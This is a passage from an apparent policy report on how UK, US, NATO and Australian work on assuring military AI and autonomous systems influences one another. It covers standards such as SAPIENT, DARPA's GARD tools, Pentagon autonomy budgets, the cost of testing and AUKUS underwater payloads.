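| Michael Boardman of Dstl took his account of control into NATO's work | UK to NATO | Shared person and ideas |
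| The US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA sat on the NATO team that preceded HFM-330 | US to NATO | Shared membership |
| The British rules credit a paper on data by Dstl's Rob Ashmore and York academics; AMLAS uses the same four tests | Dstl and York to UK policy | Citation |
| SAPIENT became a British standard, and Dutch forces used compliant equipment at a NATO summit | UK to allies | Adopted standard, fielded system |
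| British algorithms processed data on US patrol aircraft | UK to US | Trial use |
| DARPA gave GARD tools to the Pentagon's AI office | US to US | Handover |
| The University of New South Wales works on an ASIMOV contract | US money to Australian researchers | Contract |

The citation and the adopted standard are the strongest entries. Sitting on the same committee proves only that people met, and they meet often because the field is small. Alexander Blanchard, who criticised the Australian method in work that Britain's ministry funded, is on the AutoPractices Project team. Zena Assaad and Netta Goussac, who criticised Australia's 2026 policy, were among the project's 49 specialists.

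Broadly, allied work produced guidance and American work produced techniques, but their influence did not divide the same way. NATO's principle of reliability closely follows the Pentagon's earlier one, so the most widely shared piece of guidance probably came from Washington. SAPIENT, an allied technical standard, has a clearer record of use by several countries' forces than any DARPA tool described here.

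The influence of American techniques is also hard to trace. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (GARD) lists a test bed, a toolbox, a benchmark dataset and training materials that anyone can use, by researchers from IBM, MITRE, Google and elsewhere. An allied laboratory could download them without leaving any public record. DARPA acknowledges that the toolbox began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, lists GARD among the research it follows, but none of the allied policies described here requires a project to use GARD's tools.

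### The largest buyer

American purchasing may matter more than American research. The Pentagon requested US$13.4 billion for autonomy in 2026, the first year it gave the subject its own budget category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Of that, US$734 million was for underwater systems, nearly 40 times what Explainable AI received in 2019. DefenseScoop reports a request of US$53.6 billion for 2027, although that category also covers drone platforms and logistics.

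Allies can pay much less for assurance when the Pentagon also demands good evidence, because the supplier can spread the cost of testing over more units. Suppose a full test programme for a new mine-hunting boat costs US$5 million. Across 1,000 American boats, that comes to US$5,000 each. If only Australia insists on the tests and buys 20 boats, the tests add US$250,000 to the cost of each boat, and the supplier may decide that the order isn't worth the trouble.

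US policy may be about to demand less. The Cipher Brief quotes a Pentagon official as saying that policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, and that the United States wants "autonomous mine-seeking capabilities" for the Strait of Hormuz. Defense One (2026) describes a commentary's socio-technical warning about the US budget, that much of the 2027 money will be wasted if the military spends it before working out how operators will train on, use and maintain the systems.

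Smaller buyers still have some power. Australia's regulators can refuse a permit for a boat that the US Navy already uses, and SAPIENT spread from a much smaller buyer because competing firms could adopt its open message format. Australia's scientists also help to check what Defence buys. DSTG gave technical assurance in a competition that has become a lasting route for Defence to obtain Australian drones. But in November, Ferguson (2026), in *Embracing autonomy in the land domain*, was still asking how buyers could validate the many systems on the market.

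In May 2026 the three AUKUS partners announced shared payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles, according to *AUKUS pillar two lunges for an operational capability*, an opinion piece in Baird Maritime. The payloads would help each country's craft to navigate, detect and attack, and are due for delivery in 2027. John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, admitted that the partners had "talked too much and delivered too little". If an American sonar classifier goes into an Australian vehicle, Australia will have to accept American test results, repeat the tests itself or use the classifier without them. The partners have little more than a year to decide which.
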